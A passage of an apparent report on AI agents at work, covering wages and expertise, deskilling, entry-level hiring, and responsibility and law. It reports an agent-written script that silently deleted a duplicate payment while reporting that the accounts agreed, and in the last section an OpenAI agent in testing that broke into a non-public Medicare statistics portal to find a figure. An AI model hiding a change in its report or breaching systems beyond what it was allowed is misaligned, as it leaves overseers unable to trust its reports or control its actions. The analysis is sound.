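Computers took over much of the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the first job came to require more expertise and the second less. Accounting clerks no longer did basic bookkeeping, which left them with the problem-solving. Inventory clerks still counted and stocked goods, but they lost the checks that took some knowledge, such as flagging goods priced below a government minimum.

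| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

In 1980 the inventory clerks earned more than the accounting clerks. By 2018 they earned about a third less.

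To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the words in official job descriptions, on the theory that experts use rare words specific to one field, such as "arbitrage". They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. An increase of one standard deviation in a job's expertise went with about 18 per cent higher wages, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 per cent lower employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with both employment and pay rising in jobs that gained tasks.

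The two researchers also checked that the pattern didn't just reflect which jobs happened to be doing well. They used the routine tasks each job had in 1977 to predict how automation would change it. Pay fell where the routine tasks had been the expert part of the job and rose where they had been the simple part.

The effect is usually smaller than it was for the clerks. A full standard deviation is a very large change, since the average expertise that American jobs demanded rose by less than a hundredth of one per decade. Changes in expertise alone account for about 4 per cent of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson call their evidence illustrative rather than definitive, and accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each clerk's output grew faster than firms' need for the work.

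If the pattern holds for agents, the same software will raise the value of one person's work and lower another's. Nobody paid the accountant to write Python, so she loses nothing when an agent does it. Many programmers may lose, because writing code was the expert part of their job. In the Claude Code sessions, users who knew their subject succeeded more often, which fits this view, but the data cover success and not pay.

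### Pay and demand in 2026

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis compared wages in 205 American occupations for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. On average, an occupation's exposure to AI was unrelated to its wage growth since late 2022. But the relationship varied with the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers get over beginners in the same job. Where the premium was zero, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with 0.28 percentage points less wage growth. Where it was among the highest, as for lawyers and credit analysts, the same increase was associated with about 0.2 points more. Davis thinks AI replaces what people learn from books but complements what they learn from practice.

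These effects are small compared with the rise of about 2.2 points in wage growth across all 205 occupations over the same period. *Practice Makes Perfect* (October 2026) finds that schooling now adds less to pay in the occupations most exposed to AI. In those occupations, each year of experience adds more than it used to early in a career but less later on, perhaps because some of what long-serving workers know is tied to routines that AI is changing. Someone with 25 years in a job may therefore gain less than someone with eight.

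The evidence from job advertisements is more mixed. Klein Teeselink and Carey analysed hundreds of millions of them in 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, but the change also depended on which tasks those were.

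The consultancy PwC used Autor and Thompson's method to sort jobs for its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*. PwC says that AI is making 22 per cent of advertised jobs more expert and 52 per cent less expert. Between 2021 and 2025, advertised salaries rose by 37 per cent in the first group and 26 per cent in the second, as Autor and Thompson would expect. But postings have also grown faster in the first group, by 39 per cent since 2018 compared with 17 per cent in the second, and Autor and Thompson would expect them to grow more slowly there.

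Job postings measure vacancies rather than employment, and demand for some kinds of expert work may be growing quickly anyway. It is also hard to decide which of a job's tasks required expertise. PwC says spreadsheets took over the harder tasks of bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson classify accounting clerks as having lost their easier tasks, and the clerks' rising pay supports that view. If researchers can disagree about a job forty years later, classifying today's jobs by what AI might do to them is much less certain.

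Much of the other evidence concerns skill with AI tools rather than expertise in the subject. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed 1,700 recruiters in the United States and Britain pairs of CVs that differed only in whether they listed AI skills. Candidates who listed them were 8 to 15 per cent more likely to get an interview. The experiment isolates the effect of listing AI skills on getting an interview, but not on pay. PwC Australia's *PwC’s 2026 AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the average wage premium for AI skills at 62 per cent, but jobs that ask for those skills differ from other jobs in many ways, so the skills may not explain the whole premium. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports that more than 60 per cent of companies in a survey by Payscale,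 a pay-data firm, had changed their job listings to seek AI skills, but not all of them paid more for those skills.

LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) analysed 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg and found that employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making and leadership along with AI skills. But the data end in 2023, before most firms had agents to direct, and an employer can easily ask for judgement in an advertisement without valuing it in practice.

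Directing agents is also rarely a job in itself. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* counts nearly 90,000 jobs that list skills with agents, but hardly any mention agents in the title. If most people who direct agents are accountants, lawyers and managers, a separate wage for directing agents will be hard to find in the statistics.

### Company accounts

Microsoft describes the work of Kitty Boxall, a legal expert who no longer reviews contracts and now works in a technical team, designing agents that do legal work. Boxall decides what the team should build, sets the standard for good work and refines the agents when they fall short. The team doesn't have to wait for a lawyer's opinion, so it can fix a fault and test again sooner.

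Microsoft also describes a team at a Norwegian bank that was using Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to summarise a compliance report of several hundred pages. Someone asked why the report was so long, and it is now six pages. That question is a good example of opportunity judgement, and it probably saved more time than any summary could.

Both stories show that the work exists, but not how common it is or what it pays. Microsoft sells the tools and has an incentive to choose encouraging examples. It gives no figures for the quality of Boxall's agents, and a bank that cuts a compliance report to six pages might later find that it needed some of what it cut. Microsoft also expects that everyone will eventually have much of this specialised skill. If so, the people who have it now may earn a premium only for a while.

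### Can one person know what and another know how?

Boxall brings legal knowledge to a team that knows how to build software. In the economists' model of teams, this split has drawbacks. Suppose one person is good at spotting opportunities and another at judging results. If the judge is in charge of carrying out the work, the spotter has to explain every idea, but if the spotter is in charge, the two need to talk only when an attempt succeeds. With ten ideas and four successes, that means four conversations instead of ten, though having to explain each success gives the spotter a little less reason to pursue an idea. If a tool made nine attempts in ten succeed, there would be nine conversations instead of ten, so most of the difference would disappear.

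There is some evidence that a better tool shifts the advantage to people who spot uses for it. When researchers got access to Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap motion-tracking camera system, machine vision specialists published less, while generalists who were better at spotting uses for it benefited. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that knowing how to build such a system had lost value relative to knowing what to do with one.

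Autor and Thompson point out that people often do simple tasks themselves because only they have the knowledge the task needs. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because nobody else knows why they spent the money. An AI agent doesn't have this information either, so the traveller still has to provide it.

The harder question is whether someone can know what is feasible without having done the work. Agents help with part of this. If an agent can build a rough version in ten minutes, a person can use it to test whether an idea is possible, instead of having to ask an experienced programmer. Failed attempts take little time, so a poor sense of what is feasible matters less.

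A rough version shows less about what will go wrong later. Leth's question about two devices exposed a fault in a design that would have worked perfectly on one device. The accountant's script also ran without errors. People who have done the work recognise this kind of fault because they have seen it before.

But she did need experience in accounting. She can direct an agent that writes Python without ever having written any, because her reasons for rejecting its results come from years of reconciling accounts by hand. One person can decide what to do while another person or an agent knows how to do it, when the two skills come from different trades. Within one trade, people have mostly learned what to ask for by doing the work themselves, so an employer who wants someone to direct the accounting agent should still look for a person who has closed the books.

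## Learning and losing the skill to direct

The accountant learned what a payment in transit looks like by closing the books every month. Now that an agent does the matching, she gets less of that practice, and her successor may get none. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in chemical plants and cockpits.

### The operator who must take over

Designers automated plants partly because they thought human operators were unreliable, yet they left the operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system failed. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Operators who have only watched for years lose this skill and control the plant like beginners again. Taking over also demands more skill than normal running,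 because something has already gone wrong.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge thought watching an automated process was hard. Even a motivated person can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

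Much of this applies to agents. The accountant can direct her agent because of work she did before she had it, and clicking through permission prompts is much like filling in the log. But a pilot may have only seconds to take over, while the accountant can take a day, ask a colleague or have another agent explain the script. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The accountant also still practises part of her skill, since she now sets objectives and judges results more often.

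She risks losing her knowledge of how the work goes wrong, which tells her where to look for mistakes. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. The accountant's script did something similar when it deleted a payment and reported that everything agreed. A plant's designers could at least list many of the faults to train for, but nobody can draw up such a list for an agent that picks its own method each time.

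### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They paid 52 programmers to write two small programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write the programs, then took a quiz without AI on finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts.

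The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with it finished. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how such code fails.

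Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant by how they used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
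| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the group without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent. People in the first and last rows all let the assistant write the code, and the main difference was that those in the last row then asked questions about it. But that row has only two people, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked questions may have been keener or better to begin with, so an employer who told everyone to ask questions might not get the same scores.

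The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a career. Participants were told to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee, which is closer to a job than to a course. Anthropic calls the sample mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result concerns experienced people learning something new at least as much as beginners. The assistant was an older model in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, because wording a question made people think about the task.

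In their first trial run, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and a stricter warning reduced this only to about 25 per cent. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens. An employer who wants trainees to practise without AI may need to do more than tell them not to use it.

### When help improves learning

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports better results for learners than some other studies do. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI, and then all took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student past about 61 per cent of those who hadn't. The advantage was still there a week later. In a March version of the paper,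 Contractor and Reyes reported that middling students gained most, and that part of the gain came from spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

One explanation for the two experiments' different results is that the AI took over different parts of the work. The students were tested on facts and concepts, and AI relieved them of some writing, which left more time to learn that material. The programmers with AI fell furthest behind on finding faults, and they had run into fewer faults while they worked. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also fits this explanation. It tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could ask for its help, and those who let the help replace their own reasoning improved less.

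A trainee accountant reconciling accounts might learn faster if an agent matched the obvious entries and left her to explain the rest. If the agent explained those too, she would finish sooner but learn little about why accounts disagree.

Some people seem to find a useful way of working with AI on their own. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This association did not appear among users linked to the teams for two elite contests, and among newcomers who reached the university contest, a shift towards AI was associated with better results when AI was banned. The researchers think that contests without AI filter out people who let AI replace their practice. This filtering doesn't help those people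 learn.

Companies' own data on AI use will mostly miss whether people are gaining or losing the skill to direct it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such data show people using skills they already have, but give very little evidence of whether anyone is acquiring new ones. For example, Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that users who knew their subject succeeded more often, but it couldn't show how future users would gain that knowledge.

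### Nineteen endoscopists

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge the quality of this work by the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the appointment date determined whether the AI was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

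The share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 27.6 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it.

Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations they did, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones. The researchers still found a drop after allowing for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The drop was larger among the five women doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the 14 men, from 25.2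 to 22.4 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance.

Examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than the doctors had found without it a few months earlier. The AI may have made the doctors less attentive even while they were using it. The patients or the workload may also have changed, lowering every rate, in which case lost skill explains less of the fall. The difference is small enough that it may also be due to chance.

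A later trial in Norway was better designed to separate these explanations. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
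|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, their rate was about the same as at the start, after allowing for differences between patients, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

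This doesn't overturn the Polish result. The Norwegian figures are precise enough to rule out a loss among experienced doctors as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The Polish clinics counted adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian measure would miss a decline limited to spotting tiny growths. The Polish data fit such a decline, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't fall. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

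An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre gave both the argument that the loss might not matter if AI finds more cancers overall and the counterargument that a biased system, left unsupervised, could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps is less likely to catch those mistakes. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is closer to the work of Bainbridge's operators than to directing an agent, and nobody has published a comparable before-and-after study of people who delegate whole tasks.

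### Where experts come from

A doctor who has lost some skill can regain it with practice. It is harder to make up for skill that was never learned, and most professions have taught it through routine work. NPower (2026), an American charity that trains people for technology jobs, lists helpdesk tickets, data entry, basic coding and reconciliation, the work on which accountants trained, as tasks that built skills and let beginners prove they were reliable.

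For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years comparing traditional and robotic surgery in American hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part throughout and does more as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do nearly everything from a console, and trainees mostly watched. The hospitals' official training failed most of them. The minority who became competent had specialised in robotics early, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required.

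Agents could have a similar effect in offices because routine work pays for training there too. Suppose a junior costs the accountant's firm £30,000 a year and does £26,000 worth of matching entries, so training her costs the firm £4,000. If an agent can do the matching for £1,000, her matching is worth no more than that, and training her costs at least £29,000. Once trained, she can take a job elsewhere, so each firm would prefer to hire someone another firm has trained. NPower's research with the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, found employers looking for early-career staff who already have two or three years' experience.

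### The missing beginners

In November 2026 the institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. It estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say firms never hired these workers, rather than laying them off.

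The finding most directly relevant to beginners is much smaller. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If 40 in every 100 postings were normally for beginners, a drop of this size would leave 37 to 39.

Earlier figures look more dramatic. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports that the entry-level share fell from 43 to 28 per cent in software and from 41 to 26 per cent in consulting. In New York, entry-level postings fell by about 37 per cent between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). But 2022 was the peak of the hiring boom after the pandemic, and in 2024 agents could do little of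 a junior's job unaided, so AI can hardly account for most of that fall.

The November report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of that boom as possible causes. SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption* cites researchers who blame firms' reluctance to let inexperienced staff work remotely more than they blame AI. Black Enterprise's *Workers Without College Degrees Are Thriving In A Tough Job Market* (2026) notes that more graduates are also competing for the same professional jobs.

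The employment data also conflict. Semafor's *Debatable* cites a Stanford estimate that early-career jobs in fields exposed to AI fell by 4.8 per cent in a year, and a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms grew their workforce by 10.2 per cent in the two years after adopting AI and their entry-level staff by even more. Growing firms may simply be more likely to buy AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that American job openings rose in October 2026, led by finance and professional services. But hiring held steady, and an opening in finance may well require five years' experience.

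AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners somewhat, but it explains less of the shortfall than the headline figure of 1.5 million suggests. If high interest rates caused the shortfall, firms will hire juniors again when borrowing gets cheaper, and the professions will have lost a few years' intake. If agents now do the work that paid for juniors' training, cheaper borrowing won't bring that hiring back.

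### Learning to judge without doing

One reply is that people can learn judgement without learning to do the work. An editor can tell that a chapter drags without being able to write a better one, and a hospital manager can run a surgical department without having performed surgery. Agents might speed up this learning. A trainee who reconciles accounts by hand might finish three sets in a week, but she could examine 50 that an agent had prepared, and see more kinds of error in a month than an accountant who learned by hand saw in a year.

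People can learn to direct work they haven't learned by doing, but editors have read thousands of manuscripts and found out what readers thought of them, and managers rely on specialists who did learn by doing. Bainbridge's point about feedback applies to a trainee who approves 50 reconciliations, since she learns nothing from them unless someone tells her which were wrong. She also has to look for the faults herself. In the experiment, the programmers who repeatedly had the assistant find faults for them saw plenty of errors but got the lowest scores.

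The stronger part of the reply is that people should let some skills go. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because anyone can fix a syntax error with a web search. The accountant needs no Python, and her successor probably doesn't need to match entries quickly. A skill is worth keeping if someone needs it to notice a mistake or to keep working when the system is down. Knowing that two identical payments can both be real meets that test, as does knowing why a payment is missing in March and present in April. The test is hard to apply in advance, though, because people often discover what a routine task taught them only after they stop doing it.

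### What employers and schools have tried

Most of the new programmes are too recent to have results. According to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), RAISE US began in June 2026 with more than $500 million and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first pilots, in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, include AI job matching, a longer "service year" for new graduates and insurance for workers who take a pay cut. Of these, only the service year would give beginners work experience. Colorado wants every pupil who leaves high school by 2029 to have a credential, college credits or good work experience, but *Breaking the Bottleneck* (Leiden, Kiernan and Artze-Vega, 2026) found that demand for placements already far exceeds supply.

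Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that medicine has no established remedy for lost skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators if managers rejected that idea. She added that simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so training should teach general strategies for working out what has gone wrong.

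The accountant's firm could try both with little effort. Once a quarter, her trainee could reconcile a month's accounts by hand before seeing the agent's version, then explain every difference. In other months, the accountant could plant errors in the agent's results, including a double payment, and afterwards tell the trainee which ones she had missed. The accountant could use the number missed to judge whether the trainee was learning, and could take the same test herself.

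## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the accountant never learns about the rule on identical rows, and her script runs for a year. In that time the firm pays its supplier £840 twice, and the finance director signs the reconciliation because everything agrees. By the time an auditor finds the mistake, the supplier has gone bankrupt and the money is lost. The firm's owners ask who is responsible, which could mean any of four things:

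- Who or what caused the loss? A clerk paid twice, an agent wrote the rule, and the script hid the result.
- Who is to blame? This means finding someone who did wrong and could have done otherwise.
- Who is legally liable, and so has to pay or accept a penalty?
- Who has to explain it to the people entitled to ask?

The party that helps to cause a loss, the one that has to explain it and the one that bears it can all be different. An AI agent may have helped to cause the loss, but fining it would be useless. The finance director has to explain the accounts to the auditor even if he did nothing wrong, and the firm bears the loss whether or not anyone was at fault. Accountability combines explaining an outcome with bearing its consequences, and it doesn't require blame. People arguing about AI often confuse these kinds of responsibility, as when a company shows that nobody intended the harm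 and suggests that nobody should have to pay for it.

### A gap, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary machine decides its rules, and an operator who follows the manual can predict its behaviour. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so the maker can't foresee what it will do and the operator can't correct it in time. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept a gap that its usual ways of assigning responsibility couldn't fill.

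Most of today's agents don't learn between one job and the next, but they fit his description in another way, because nobody wrote the rules they follow. No programmer at the company that made the accountant's agent decided it should delete identical rows. However, people can often foresee a kind of act even when they can't foresee the particular one. Someone who lets a dog loose beside a busy road can foresee that a car might swerve, without knowing which one. Similarly, anyone who has used coding agents for a while knows that they make choices without mentioning them.

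The usual reply to Matthias is that organisations already answer for acts nobody at the top chose. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist, the employer normally pays, even if it trained the driver well and told him to slow down. The maker of a kettle that catches fire pays even if nobody proves it was careless. On this view, Matthias found cases where nobody can be blamed, but much liability has never depended on blame.

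The reply is largely right about compensation, but the comparison with employees is imperfect. An employer pays for harm a driver causes because the driver did something legally wrong. An AI agent can't be negligent in law, so judges or legislators have to decide to treat its act as the firm's own. Compensation may also leave people unsatisfied. The philosopher John Danaher wrote in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who have been harmed look for someone who deserves punishment, and may pick a scapegoat if they can't find one.

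In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operators of older automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, lost control. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors, but other people had designed the system that handed them the aircraft just as its speed readings failed.

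Matthias feared that nobody would be to blame, and Elish feared that the wrong person would be blamed. Both can happen in the same case, because when nobody clearly deserves the blame, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the outcome.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written with autonomous weapons in mind, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for avoiding both problems. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

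Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Someone who approves commands they don't understand fails the tracing condition, and a well-designed system might meet both conditions while nobody is watching it. The accountant's script fails on tracking because her reasons for reconciling the accounts, such as catching double payments, had no effect on how it treated the bank's file. It also fails on tracing, because she understood the accounts but not the script, and the agent's developer understood agents but had never seen her accounts. Tracing requires one person who understands enough of both, and few firms that use agents could name such a person.

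### Three tests for one loss

Three questions make these conditions easier to use. Could the person have known this might happen? Could they have prevented it? Did they have the authority to decide? Here they are applied to the lost £840.

| | Could they have known? | Could they have prevented it? | Did they have the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user (the accountant) | Yes, by testing a month with a double payment | Yes, with one sentence to the agent | Over the script's rules, but perhaps not over whether to use an agent |
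| The approver (the finance director) | Hardly, since the report looked clean | Only by asking how the script reads the bank's file | Yes, he could refuse to sign |
| The employer (the firm) | Yes, it knew that software had replaced a manual check | Yes, by paying for a second check or planted errors | Yes |
| The developer of the agent | That agents make such choices, but not this one | Partly, by having the agent list its assumptions | Over the agent, but not over the firm's books |

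The finance director is the likely crumple zone because he signed the page, though nothing on it gave him a reason to refuse. The firm does worst on the three tests taken together, so it should bear the loss, and if the £840 had belonged to a client, the firm should repay the client. The accountant deserves some criticism because her test was too narrow, though the agent never told her there was anything to test.

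Responsibility would shift if details of the story changed slightly. If the agent had written "identical rows removed" in its summary and the accountant had skipped it, more of the blame would be hers. If the developer had already received a hundred complaints about deleted payments, it could hardly say it didn't know about the problem. If the firm had halved the accountant's time for closing the books, it would have created the conditions for the mistake, since people who gain little from checking tend to skip it.

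A firm could avoid responsibility under the test of knowledge by never asking how its scripts work, because it could then truthfully say that it didn't know. "Could have known" therefore has to include whatever a reasonable check would have revealed.

The developer's share of responsibility is the most disputed. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about a review of Australian law by 64 experts, quotes its lead author, Greg Sadler, who wants each risk to fall on whoever can best manage it. Sadler compares making businesses responsible for faults inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. His objection is fair when the fault is in the model, but it is weaker in the £840 case, because the firm could have caught the mistake without knowing how the model works.

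### The law in December 2026

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it told him that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the same website, they couldn't claim after travelling. The airline refused his claim and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. Because it rested on the airline's failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, it also leaves open whether a company that had taken such care would be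 liable.

A similar California law, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause, so part of Matthias's problem remains. The law on contracts is more settled. Most American states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the workshop's agent orders too much timber from an American supplier, the owner will probably have to pay for it.

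The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight before any harm occurs. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, ignore its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They will not apply to most office agents, including the accountant's, because those agents do nothing on the high-risk list.

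The EU's new product liability rules take effect much sooner. They cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and count software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect if the maker withholds evidence, or if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by later updates under their control.

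The rules compensate individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A patient injured by a faulty dosing program could claim, but a firm that lost £840 could not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for other kinds of loss therefore depend on each country's law.

Criminal law is the hardest area of law to apply to AI agents, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter*, a legal commentary from July 2025, describes a hypothetical case in which a struggling hospital lets an agent choose billing codes and send invoices. If the agent overcharged, prosecutors would have to show that a person or the company had the required state of mind, and the commentary predicts that they would turn to civil law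 instead.

### When oversight excuses the system

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Green found that they expect people to catch errors that people mostly miss. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm and point to the official who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that its oversight plan works in tests. The public would then have a chance to reject the algorithm.

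Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which supports Green's claim about errors. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, and there are good replies to it. Besides the human oversight required by Article 14, the AI Act makes providers manage risks, measure accuracy and keep logs, so adding an overseer doesn't make a bad system lawful. But the Act lets most providers check their own compliance, which weakens this reply.

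The power to refuse can be worth having even if people seldom use it. Utah pharmacists, for example, can send any prescription renewal to a physician. But that power doesn't make people a safeguard against errors they won't see.

The wording of Article 14 may also leave room for Green's proposal. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and a regulator could ask for test results to prove it, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch. An agency could then assume that its overseers will catch only that share of real errors, and decide whether it is still willing to use the system. Nobody will know how strictly regulators interpret "effectively" until the duty applies.

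### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement, reports that OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it found a way into the non-public part of the site and searched system information and source code for the answer. OpenAI says it hadn't authorised any of this and found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

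Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
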